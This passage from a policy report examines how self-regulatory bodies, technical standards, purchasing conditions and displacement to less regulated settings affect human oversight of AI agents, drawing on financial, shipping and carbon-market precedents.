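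Thomas also argues that wrongdoing would be easier to see in a small membership, whereas the fraudster Bernard Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. But Madoff was a prominent member, having chaired Nasdaq. His case suggests that prominence can protect a firm from suspicion, which is a particular danger in an industry with only a dozen or so large developers.

### Constitutional limits on private regulators

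Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control of binding decisions. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper by Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas. Frazier finds a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority over AI, but warns that audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may overlook.

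A federal appeals court concluded, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. A self-regulatory body for AI probably could not rely on quick expulsion either. It could still threaten to expel a careless firm, but the firm could keep operating during the review.

Writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, Morgan (2026) argues more broadly in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, because its staff enforce federal law without being appointed as the Constitution requires for officers of the United States. The foundation has made the same argument in a brief in another case. If the courts accepted it, an AI regulator built on FINRA's model would have the same defect.

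A more cautious design would have the SRO do the technical work, such as testing whether a firm's reviewers notice planted errors, and let a federal agency decide on any fine or suspension. This should be easier to defend in court, but it gives up some of the speed that makes an SRO attractive.

### One body or several

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this loss of speed as a general pattern. When Congress set up the system in 1934, it left exchanges to govern themselves while the SEC held powers in reserve. By 1975, after repeated failures, Congress had given the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. Tight government control protects fairness but brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

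Cato also thinks FINRA is a poor model for AI because one organisation would have to write standards, inspect companies, judge disputes and block products across very different fields. It proposes several specialised bodies with a common federal minimum, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject. For instance, the US cybersecurity agency would supervise the body for cyber risks.

Separate self-regulatory bodies for different kinds of work suit the supervision of agents better than a single AI regulator does. A nurse who checks an agent's medical advice needs different skills and a different caseload from a clerk who checks invoices. But if firms can choose between bodies, the bodies may compete for members by offering easier rules, a danger that Cato acknowledges. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a federal regulator with a reputation for lighter supervision, and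 it nearly collapsed within a year. Congress later abolished that regulator. Assigning each agent to a body according to the work it does would give firms less choice.

### Lessons from financial crises

In a September 2026 paper for the Roosevelt Institute, former Treasury official Graham Steele raised lessons from past financial crises, including one about who pays for the checking. Before 2008, companies that issued mortgage investments paid agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed. The Council on Foreign Relations considers this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The Council recommends that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards, and that AI companies fund shared testing equipment.

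From 2004, the SEC ran a voluntary programme to supervise the largest investment banks as whole groups. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were both in the programme when they collapsed in 2008, and the SEC's chairman ended it that September, saying that voluntary regulation did not work. Hassabis's plan would also begin as a voluntary scheme, so when it becomes compulsory matters a great deal.

Gadinis would use accounting as the model instead. Since 2001, the board that writes international accounting standards has had full-time members who give up their ties to firms, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. Gadinis wants AI developers to follow a similar written standard and independent auditors to check that they do. But independent standards didn't prevent the American energy company Enron from collapsing in 2001 after the auditor it paid approved misleading accounts.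 Congress responded by replacing the profession's self-regulation with a public board that inspects auditors.

An SRO for agents could avoid part of this problem by choosing the inspectors itself and paying them from a common fund. An invoice firm could not then choose a lenient inspector, and an inspector would not lose a client by reporting that the firm's clerks approve everything. Thomas suggests a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it.

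## Technical standards and purchasing conditions

An insurer or a large customer can hold a firm to a minimum of human oversight, even where no law or membership body does, by refusing to deal with it until it meets a published standard. A technical standard is a document in which experts, usually on a committee, set requirements for a product or an organisation. Most standards are voluntary. Whether a standard protects human oversight of AI agents depends on how hard it is for a firm to refuse it and whether it requires human involvement at all.

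### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to refuse

A law can reward firms that follow a standard. Under the EU AI Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission requested and has officially cited, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but must then show that it is good enough. If a system follows the standard, the regulator has to show that it still falls short, which reverses the burden of proof in the train crew rule. The presumption therefore makes a strict standard the minimum in practice, but it also protects firms that do little if the standard is weak.

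American law sometimes does something similar. A Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Business partners can make a standard just as hard to avoid. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require shops, through their contracts with banks, to follow a security standard called PCI DSS. Few online shops could survive without card payments, so they comply even where no law requires it. But compliance slips between inspections. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that only about 28% of the organisations it examined in 2019 had stayed fully compliant.

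Courts can also use a standard to decide what counts as reasonable care. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges off New Jersey in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. Few tugs carried reliable receivers, but a federal appeals court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Published advice makes such a finding easier. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends that developers pause an agent's high-risk actions for human review and log who approved them. If an agent sent $200,000 to a fraudster without such a review, the victim's lawyer could cite that guidance, although a court wouldn't have to follow it.

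### The European standard on human oversight

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight as one subject of the harmonised standards in development. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards, and its draft on human oversight also covers logging and transparency.

The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC assigned six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts to finish, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes disputes among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods, governance and who may take part. The experts had to work quickly and still reach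 broad agreement. Lawmakers postponed the Act's high-risk duties partly because of these delays.

Even after the human-oversight standard is published, providers can't rely on it for the presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The final text is unlikely to require a person to approve each action, since the Act itself doesn't. It could still make "effectively" in Article 14 testable, for example by requiring a provider to show that ordinary recruiters notice nine in ten errors planted in a hiring agent's rankings. Or it could require only documents describing a stop button and a training course, which most providers could produce without checking whether anyone notices errors.

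An outside auditor usually won't check either version, because providers assess their own compliance for most systems on the Act's high-risk list, including the hiring agent. Some biometric systems need an outside assessment, particularly if the provider hasn't followed harmonised standards. The standards concern the provider's design, so even a demanding one would probably do little to limit how many cases an employer may give each recruiter.

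### NIST's work on agents

In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme on AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the programme's aims as wide adoption, security and interoperability among agents. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the work has three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

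Human oversight is not one of the three, though identity matters for it. If an agent pays invoices through a clerk's login, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent or the clerk approved a payment. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to respond to NIST's consultations that spring, because the resulting standards might influence government purchasing and supervision. When the programme began, it had no requirement that a firm could adopt or an auditor could check.

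Zagarella's draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, would give software a common way to request human oversight. Before each action by an agent, the system would specify how much oversight the action needs, and then record whether the action received it. The draft leaves others to calculate the risk and decide how much oversight each level requires. Unless a regulator set those rules, competitors could still choose very different thresholds, as they can under Singapore's framework.

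### ISO/IEC 42001

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, an organisation that develops or uses AI writes an AI policy, assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities and regularly checks whether its procedures work. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard covers this management system rather than how an agent behaves.

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify when a person must approve an action. A firm that processes invoices could write a policy that lets its agent pay any amount without review, record why it accepts the risk, and still be certified. An auditor might object that the risk assessment was poor, but couldn't cite a rule requiring human approval.

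Accredited certification bodies carry out the audits. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all hold certificates for at least some of their services. The worldwide total is hard to establish because many bodies issue certificates. The standard doesn't create the EU AI Act's presumption of compliance, and the European committee is writing its own standard on quality management.

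### Certifying and insuring an agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies AI agents. It launched with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, separates controls a firm "should" adopt from those it "may" adopt.

AIUC reproduces the standard in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Under the standard, an agent should use only approved tools and stay within transaction caps, and outside experts should test its use of tools at least every three months. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a "may", and the requirements to flag high-risk outputs for human review and to let users pause or stop the system are optional. A certified invoice agent could therefore make every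 payment below its cap without human approval.

AIUC-1 requires a named person to be accountable for approving changes to the system, such as a new model or the removal of a safeguard, and requires someone to sign off on the tests before launch. These approvals are rare enough for a person to take time over each one, but they don't cover day-to-day decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice that may be fraudulent.

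A firm that chooses to add human review can satisfy the auditor fairly easily. According to myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, typical evidence is a written workflow or the settings of a ticketing system, neither of which would show whether reviewers really scrutinize the outputs.

Insurance may explain why caps rank above approval. Suppose an invoice agent without controls would cause $300,000 in insured losses a year. A transaction cap costs $10,000 and prevents half of them. Having clerks approve every payment costs $180,000, as in the earlier example, and prevents 60% of the remaining $150,000, or $90,000. An insurer would insist on the cap but not on full approval. If the largest tenth of payments caused $100,000 of the remaining losses, having clerks approve only those payments would cost $18,000 and prevent $60,000, so an insurer might well demand that. The insurer would still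 count only losses the policy covers, and many people harmed by the agent may be unable to claim.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, identifies several weaknesses in AIUC-1. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent the audit covers. AIUC accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser, too, compares this arrangement to credit ratings before 2008. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused claims. The strength of that incentive depends on the share of the claims AIUC itself has to pay.

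The AICPA, the accountants' institute that oversees the widely used SOC 2 security reports, joined AIUC in October to announce a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The institute's experience with auditors could make the scheme more credible, but it wouldn't by itself make human approval compulsory.

Few companies appear to have adopted AIUC-1 so far. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* describes the first insurance policy based on it, which covers voice agents that ElevenLabs supplies to its customers. An unofficial guide, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, also names UiPath and Intercom as adopters. Three companies are too few to put pressure on competitors unless large customers start asking for the certificate.

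### How a buyer can require oversight

A buyer doesn't have to wait for a standard. Suppose a city wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. It can set its own minimum in five steps, and each step has a version that achieves very little:

| Step | Weak version | Version the city could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | "Appropriate human oversight" | A trained employee approves every payment to a new account and handles at most 60 cases a day |
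| Contract clause | The supplier will make reasonable efforts | The supplier promises this level of review and gives notice before it changes the model or the thresholds |
| Evidence | A certificate | Monthly logs of the time spent on each case |
| Audit | A yearly questionnaire | Fake invoices, sent without warning |
| Termination | Only after a proven loss | After two failed tests, with help in moving to another supplier |

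The specification matters most for competition between bidders. If the city asks only for "appropriate" oversight, the cheapest bid may well come from the company that plans the least review. Specifying a caseload requires every bidder to price the same work.

European public buyers can use model contract clauses that a group of procurement specialists developed with the European Commission's support and updated in March 2025. There is a light version for most AI systems and a full version for high-risk ones. The full version includes most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and has annexes where the parties describe the specific measures. The clauses are voluntary, and their effect depends on what the buyer writes in those annexes. A city could use the full version now, well before the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, and could apply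 it to an invoice agent that the Act doesn't classify as high-risk.

A certificate is a poor substitute for evidence about the city's own agent. AIUC, despite its commercial interest in certificates, told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a particular use is properly set up and controlled. It also recommended a fresh assessment after certain changes, including changes to approval thresholds or human-oversight controls. If a contract required this, a supplier that had passed its audit couldn't raise the approval threshold from $5,000 to $50,000 a month without a new assessment.

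The EU model clauses leave matters such as payment and liability to the main contract, so the city also has to specify in that contract what happens after a breach. Its threat to leave the supplier is believable only if it can afford to replace the agent. If a replacement would cost $500,000, the supplier may reasonably expect the city to tolerate a review that provides little real oversight and costs the city $100,000 a year.

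### What US agencies must ask for

The US government is a large enough buyer for its conditions to matter. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. The stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This would probably include an agent that screens benefit claims but not one that pays the agency's electricity bill.

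M-25-21 requires an agency to test high-impact AI and assess its likely effects before using it. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and offer those affected a way to appeal. It must also ensure human oversight that suits the use, with a fail-safe where practicable, but the memo doesn't specify when a person must approve anything. Under M-25-22, contracts for high-impact AI must let the agency meet these requirements, and suppliers must give notice before adding new AI features. The purchasing rules apply to solicitations issued from about October 2025.

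An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use after deciding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. This is more open than a private firm's decision to drop a check. But the same officer is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, and so has a reason to grant waivers readily. Small pilot projects can also be exempt, and the memoranda don't cover national security systems.

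Agencies had until April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using any system that lacked them. Another memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures for language models. Contracts must now require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". These conditions concern what a model writes, so they don't add a human check on what an agent does.

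### When the buyer wants fewer limits

Buyers can also push for fewer limits on how AI is used, as the US Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic later sought assurances that the department wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered similar terms for the department's AI contracts in general.

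The talks failed, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose much more than one contract.

Anthropic argued that current AI models aren't reliable enough to control weapons without a human, and that surveillance law hadn't kept up with what AI makes possible. Pentagon officials said they had no interest in either use, but objected to a private company deciding what the military may do within the law. The objection is serious because voters can't replace a supplier's board as they can a government, and a commander can't plan an operation around software that its maker might restrict partway through.

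The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some systems also need a senior-level review before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself could comply.

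The two sides' positions might have led to much the same practice in 2026. But the department can revise its own directive, whereas it would have needed Anthropic's agreement to change a limit in the contract. A limit that one supplier insists on is also weak when the buyer can turn to other suppliers. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted the use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. If so, a supplier could keep some limits, but the department had shown every other supplier what could happen if they refused its terms.

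Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law, holding that the department had enough grounds to consider it a security risk to keep building Claude into its systems.

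Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

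The outcome will affect how much a supplier risks by insisting on human control, but neither court was asked to decide how much human control the military should have.

### How far a buyer's conditions reach

A purchasing condition binds a supplier only in what it sells to that buyer. Even the Pentagon's designation restricts contractors only in their work for the Pentagon.

Suppose the city accounts for 3,000 of its supplier's 10,000 invoices a month. If the city requires human review of all its invoices, at $1.50 each, the supplier spends $4,500 a month. Reviewing the other 7,000 would cost another $10,500, which the supplier can avoid by changing a setting for each customer. Other customers will therefore probably get no review unless they ask and pay for it.

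A stop button or a tamper-proof log is different because once the supplier has built one for the city, it costs almost nothing to include for everyone, and a second version of the software without it would be a nuisance to maintain. Something similar happened after President Clinton ordered federal agencies in 1993 to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving power. Manufacturers soon made energy-saving computers for the whole market instead of a separate line for the government.

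Buyers can therefore spread design features more easily than staffing levels. Many buyers could require the same review, as the card companies require the same security, but each would have to give up cheaper offers from suppliers that don't provide it. A supplier that finds the condition too expensive can also decline to bid, and instead sell its agent to customers who don't require review.

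## How autonomy moves to less regulated settings

A supplier can avoid the city's rule without breaking it by turning down the city's contract and selling its unsupervised agent to other customers. This is displacement, the movement of an activity to a place, sector or form that a rule doesn't cover, and it can weaken laws as well as contracts. A firm that arranges its business to fall under a weaker rule is practising regulatory arbitrage. Displacement can also happen without planning, for example when careful firms lose customers to competitors the rule doesn't bind.

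### Routes out of a rule

The most obvious way to avoid an oversight rule is to move to another country or state. An invoice firm that must have a clerk approve large payments could move its company and its agent to a neighbouring country without that rule and serve the same customers online. The EU AI Act partly prevents this because it also covers foreign providers and deployers if people in the EU use their systems' output.

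Work can also move into a sector or use that the rule leaves out. A rule requiring two-person crews on trains could shift freight to driverless trucks. A software company may only need to describe its product differently. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes lawful ways to defeat the purpose of the EU AI Act. In one, a company presents a teaching system as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools. In another, a company describes commercial work as research, because the Act exempts AI built solely for science. Whaling provides a precedent, as Japan used a research exemption to kill about 330 whales a year.

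A company can relabel an autonomous product as an advisory one. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm might add a person who is free to ignore the system's output, then argue that the system lacks real autonomy and so isn't an AI system under the Act. That argument looks weak, since the Act's definition lists recommendations among an AI system's outputs. Relabeling works better where a law covers only decisions that software makes alone, or exempts software that advises a professional. Some firms try to get favorable wording into a law before it passes. Yew and colleagues cite Workday, a recruitment software company, which has proposed rules that would apply only if AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. A hiring agent might then fall outside the law if a recruiter looks briefly at its ranking.

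Rules that protect customers may not cover the agents a firm uses for its own work. If only companies that pay invoices for others had to review payments, a manufacturer could cancel its contract with the invoice firm, rent the same agent and pay its own suppliers without reviewing the payments. Similarly, Demis Hassabis's plan for tests up to 30 days before release wouldn't by itself cover a model that its developer used only internally.

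A firm could also hand the work to freelancers who run their own agents, perhaps paying them for each invoice and never asking how they check it. An inspector would have to find 500 freelancers instead of visiting one office. The EU AI Act would still treat the freelancers as deployers, but it excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone whose agent manages the family savings therefore has no deployer's duties, and if the agent runs on a home computer, no company may be able to stop it. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, warns that restraint by companies with private models lasts only until openly published models catch up, because people can run those without guardrails.

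A company can also keep a human reviewer but move the job abroad. Yew and colleagues imagine a company that runs its AI outside the EU and sends the output to a person there, whose decision then affects someone inside. The company could argue that the EU received a human decision rather than an AI output, although lawmakers wrote in the Act's preamble that they wanted to prevent such circumvention. At $3 an hour instead of $30, the three-minute invoice check would cost 15 cents instead of $1.50. A reviewer abroad may be just as careful, but the regulator can't easily visit and may have no power over the reviewer's employer.

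Most of these tactics are still hypothetical. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of firms using them against the Act by mid-2025, so they relied heavily on precedents from other fields. They also accept that courts may reject some of the arguments.

### When displacement cancels the benefit

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much work can move elsewhere before a rule does more harm than good. Suppose agents do 100 units of work a year. Each unit causes harm of 3 if unsupervised and 1 if supervised. A unit that moves to escape the rule causes harm of 5 because safeguards are weaker in the new setting. Perhaps nobody there keeps records of what the agent did, or victims can't sue.

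If a share s of the work moves and the rest gets supervision, the average harm per unit is

(1 − s) × 1 + s × 5 = 1 + 4s

Without the rule, the average is 3. The rule therefore reduces total harm if 1 + 4s is less than 3, which is true when less than half of the work moves.

| | Harm where the rule applies | Harm elsewhere | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Rule, nothing moves | 100 | 0 | 100 |
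| Rule, 20% moves | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Rule, 50% moves | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Rule, 70% moves | 30 | 350 | 380 |

The break-even share depends on how much supervision reduces harm. If most reviews are perfunctory and reduce harm only from 3 to 2.5, the rule does more harm than good once more than a fifth of the work moves. If the work that moves is no more dangerous than before, the rule helps unless all the work moves.

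A government that counts only the harm within its borders could badly misjudge its own rule. When 70% of the work moves, harm at home falls by 90% while total harm rises by more than 25%. Some of the harm may also come back if the displaced agents still serve customers at home. The test leaves out the cost of supervision and the value of any work that firms stop doing because of the rule.

In the earlier game between two invoice firms, relocation cost both firms the same, so either both moved or neither did. Real firms have different relocation costs, so researchers have to measure how many leave. Shipping and climate policy have much longer records of such moves than AI does.

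### Ships under foreign flags

A merchant ship follows the safety and labour rules of the country where its owner registers it, and that country also sets the ship's minimum crew. Some countries keep open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships with few conditions. Critics call these "flags of convenience". The ten largest open registers hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, but only 562 flew the Greek flag, the newspaper To Vima reports, citing UN figures.

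These shares are above the break-even point in the example, but they don't show that owners moved their ships because of safety rules. Owners also choose a flag for its taxes and fees, and a count of flags includes no comparison group of owners with lenient home rules. Open registers also don't always have low standards. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest, have generally done well in European port inspections, so a ship that moves to one of them may cause much less extra harm than the 5 in the example.

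The shipping figures are better evidence of how far an activity can move when the move is mostly paperwork, since a ship can change its flag and keep its route, cargo and customers.

### Factories under a carbon price

Since 2005 the EU has required power stations and many factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Industry warned of carbon leakage, in which production and its emissions move abroad. If the policy cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home but raises them by 20 tonnes elsewhere, the leakage rate is 20%. A rate above 100% means the policy increases total emissions. In the invoice example, the leakage rate for harm reaches 100% when half of the work moves, because harm then falls by 250 at home and rises by 250 elsewhere.

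Early simulations of climate policies mostly predicted leakage of between 5% and 30%, though a few predicted more than 100%. Studies of what companies actually did have often found less. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tracked the emissions of multinationals by region from 2007 to 2014. It found no evidence that the EU scheme had pushed their emissions out of Europe, even though multinationals should be among the quickest to shift production because they already have plants in several countries.

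Another team used confidential central-bank records to compare the foreign investments of German companies inside and outside the scheme. The researcher Nicolas Koch told Clean Energy Wire that the scheme had not caused the vast majority of the internationally active companies to invest more outside the EU.

Other studies have found evidence of leakage. *EU ETS and carbon leakage*, a working paper from the Finnish research institute ETLA, found that imports into countries in the scheme became more carbon-intensive relative to imports elsewhere. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, found that leakage occurred through investment under the EU and Chinese schemes and through electricity trade between US states. It found mixed evidence on trade in goods and on shifts within companies.

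Even the reassuring results come from a fairly mild rule. Permits were cheap for much of the period from 2007 to 2014, and the EU gave many of them away to industries it thought might leave. Low leakage under those conditions doesn't show that firms would stay if the rule cost them much more.

### Moving software and moving customers

Koch explained that the effect was particularly small in energy-intensive industries because their plants are expensive to move. By contrast, a firm can start the same AI agent in another data centre within hours, so moving an agent may be closer to changing a ship's flag than to rebuilding a steelworks. The electricity result is also closer to the case of agents, because a buyer can get power from another state without moving anything, much as a company can rent an agent from a supplier abroad.

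Customers are much harder to move. A German employer needs people for jobs in Germany, and a patient in Utah collects pills from a pharmacy nearby. If a rule applies wherever the customer is, a firm can escape it only by giving up that customer. In the two-firm game, a firm that complies earns 10 against a careful rival. If it can serve the same customers from abroad without complying, it earns 14 minus the cost of moving. If it would have to abandon the market to escape the rule, it would earn nothing there, so it will comply.

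Rules for hiring or medical care should therefore push less work elsewhere than rules for bookkeeping or programming, which a firm can do anywhere and send back as a finished file. A rule that applies only where the servers are located would probably push the most work elsewhere.

### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the permit California required. Uber argued that the cars didn't count as autonomous under the state's definition because a safety driver was always present (Fortune, 2016). California rejected this argument and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day Uber loaded its cars onto trucks bound for Arizona, which required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*).

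Uber thus tried to relabel its cars before it moved them to Arizona. But the case is imperfect evidence that an oversight rule drives firms away. California objected to the missing permit, and Uber had already planned to put two people in the front seats of each car, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016). Fortune noted that Uber already had operations in Arizona and might have been planning tests there anyway. Twenty other companies held California permits at the time, and Uber got one a few months later.

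In late 2017 Uber cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. In March 2018 one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver looked at a phone. Federal investigators mainly blamed the driver and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers, but also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a factor. California's stricter rules might not have prevented the death, since they also required only one safety driver.

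### AI products that reached Europe late

Companies can also respond to a rule by keeping a product out of the market. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, about 26% in the EU.

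GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power. It inferred these reasons from public sources, and a company may find it easier to blame a regulator than to admit a product isn't ready. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, so GovAI thinks the EU's higher figure probably reflects more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. If that is right, clearer guidance could reduce delays without weakening any protection.

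Delays have become less common, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. It also found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused any delays. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, and its human-oversight duties don't apply yet, so the study can't show how companies will respond to either.

Withholding a product is also different from moving work elsewhere. If a company releases an agent in the US but not in the EU, Europeans lose its benefits and avoid its risks, but Americans don't necessarily use it more as a result. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, wants policymakers to weigh such delays when they design AI rules. Jackson (2025), in *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, reports the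 opposing view that the EU is willing to accept late products in exchange for privacy and safety.

The best-known recent case concerns competition law. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU that year. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple argued that regulators' interpretation of the law would let other companies' assistants read messages and make purchases without the user's ongoing control. It had proposed giving rivals safe access through an intermediary program, phased in over 18 months.

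A European Commission spokesman told AP (2026) that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. Siri AI was still missing from EU iPhones in early November, and mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggested that Apple might not have finished it. No rule about human oversight kept the product out, and if Apple's reading of the law is correct, complying would have reduced human control of agents.

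When OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026, individual Pro subscribers in the EU, the UK and Switzerland could not use them. Business Premium accounts had access everywhere, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026). If fear of the EU AI Act's oversight duties had caused the delay, it should have affected business accounts instead, since those duties apply to businesses and not to personal use. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* reported that Dots reached individual users in the UK and the EU in early December.

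Sometimes a company adapts to a regulator instead of staying out of the market. Meta revised the terms of use for its Muse agent in talks with Britain's competition authority before launching it there in November, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). Techkoll's *Metas AI-agent Muse har dykt upp i appbutiker i EU* (2026) reported that the agent had also appeared in EU app stores by 7 December.

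Early explanations for a delay can also be unreliable. When OpenAI kept a voice feature out of the EU in October 2024, press reports cited the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that the ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions, and OpenAI announced the feature's release across the EU the same month.

European rules have also brought a product to the region. The EU made Meta open WhatsApp to rival chatbots, so ChatGPT has been available on it since July 2026, but only in the European Economic Area, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* (2026).

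### Sandboxes as destinations

Some states try to attract autonomous AI with regulatory sandboxes. Utah's medical trials take place in one. Utah can waive only its own laws, so a company has to serve patients there to benefit. Texas's AI law provides for a sandbox in which companies can test a system for up to 36 months.

It is much better for work to move to a sandbox than to a state with no rules. Doctors in Utah check every renewal at first, so the harm per unit of displaced work might be 2 instead of 5. The average harm in the break-even test would then be 1 + s, which stays below 3 even if all the work moves. Harm would rise as doctors checked fewer cases, unless the early results had correctly shown that the system was safe.

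States could still undercut one another to attract investment and jobs. If Utah requires doctors to agree with 98% of a system's decisions before it reduces their checks, a neighbouring state could attract the company by requiring 90%. It is hard to tell from approvals alone whether sandboxes have drawn work away from stricter states, because a company that joins a sandbox might otherwise have kept its human reviewers, launched without them elsewhere, or not offered the service at all.

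### Measuring displacement of AI agents

GovAI counted product releases, and Yew and colleagues catalogued possible tactics, but neither measured how much work firms had moved or reclassified to avoid human oversight of agents. Work that moves in-house or to individuals would be the hardest to measure, because a manufacturer that replaces its invoice service with its own agent has no reason to announce it.

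The delay to the EU AI Act's high-risk duties gives regulators time to collect a baseline. Before December 2027, they could ask a sample of firms how many of their agents' actions a person approves, where the reviewers work, and what each system's stated purpose is. If they asked again a year later, they could spot a hiring tool that was now described as a "general office assistant". They would also need figures from similar firms that the duties don't cover, since reviews may be disappearing everywhere.

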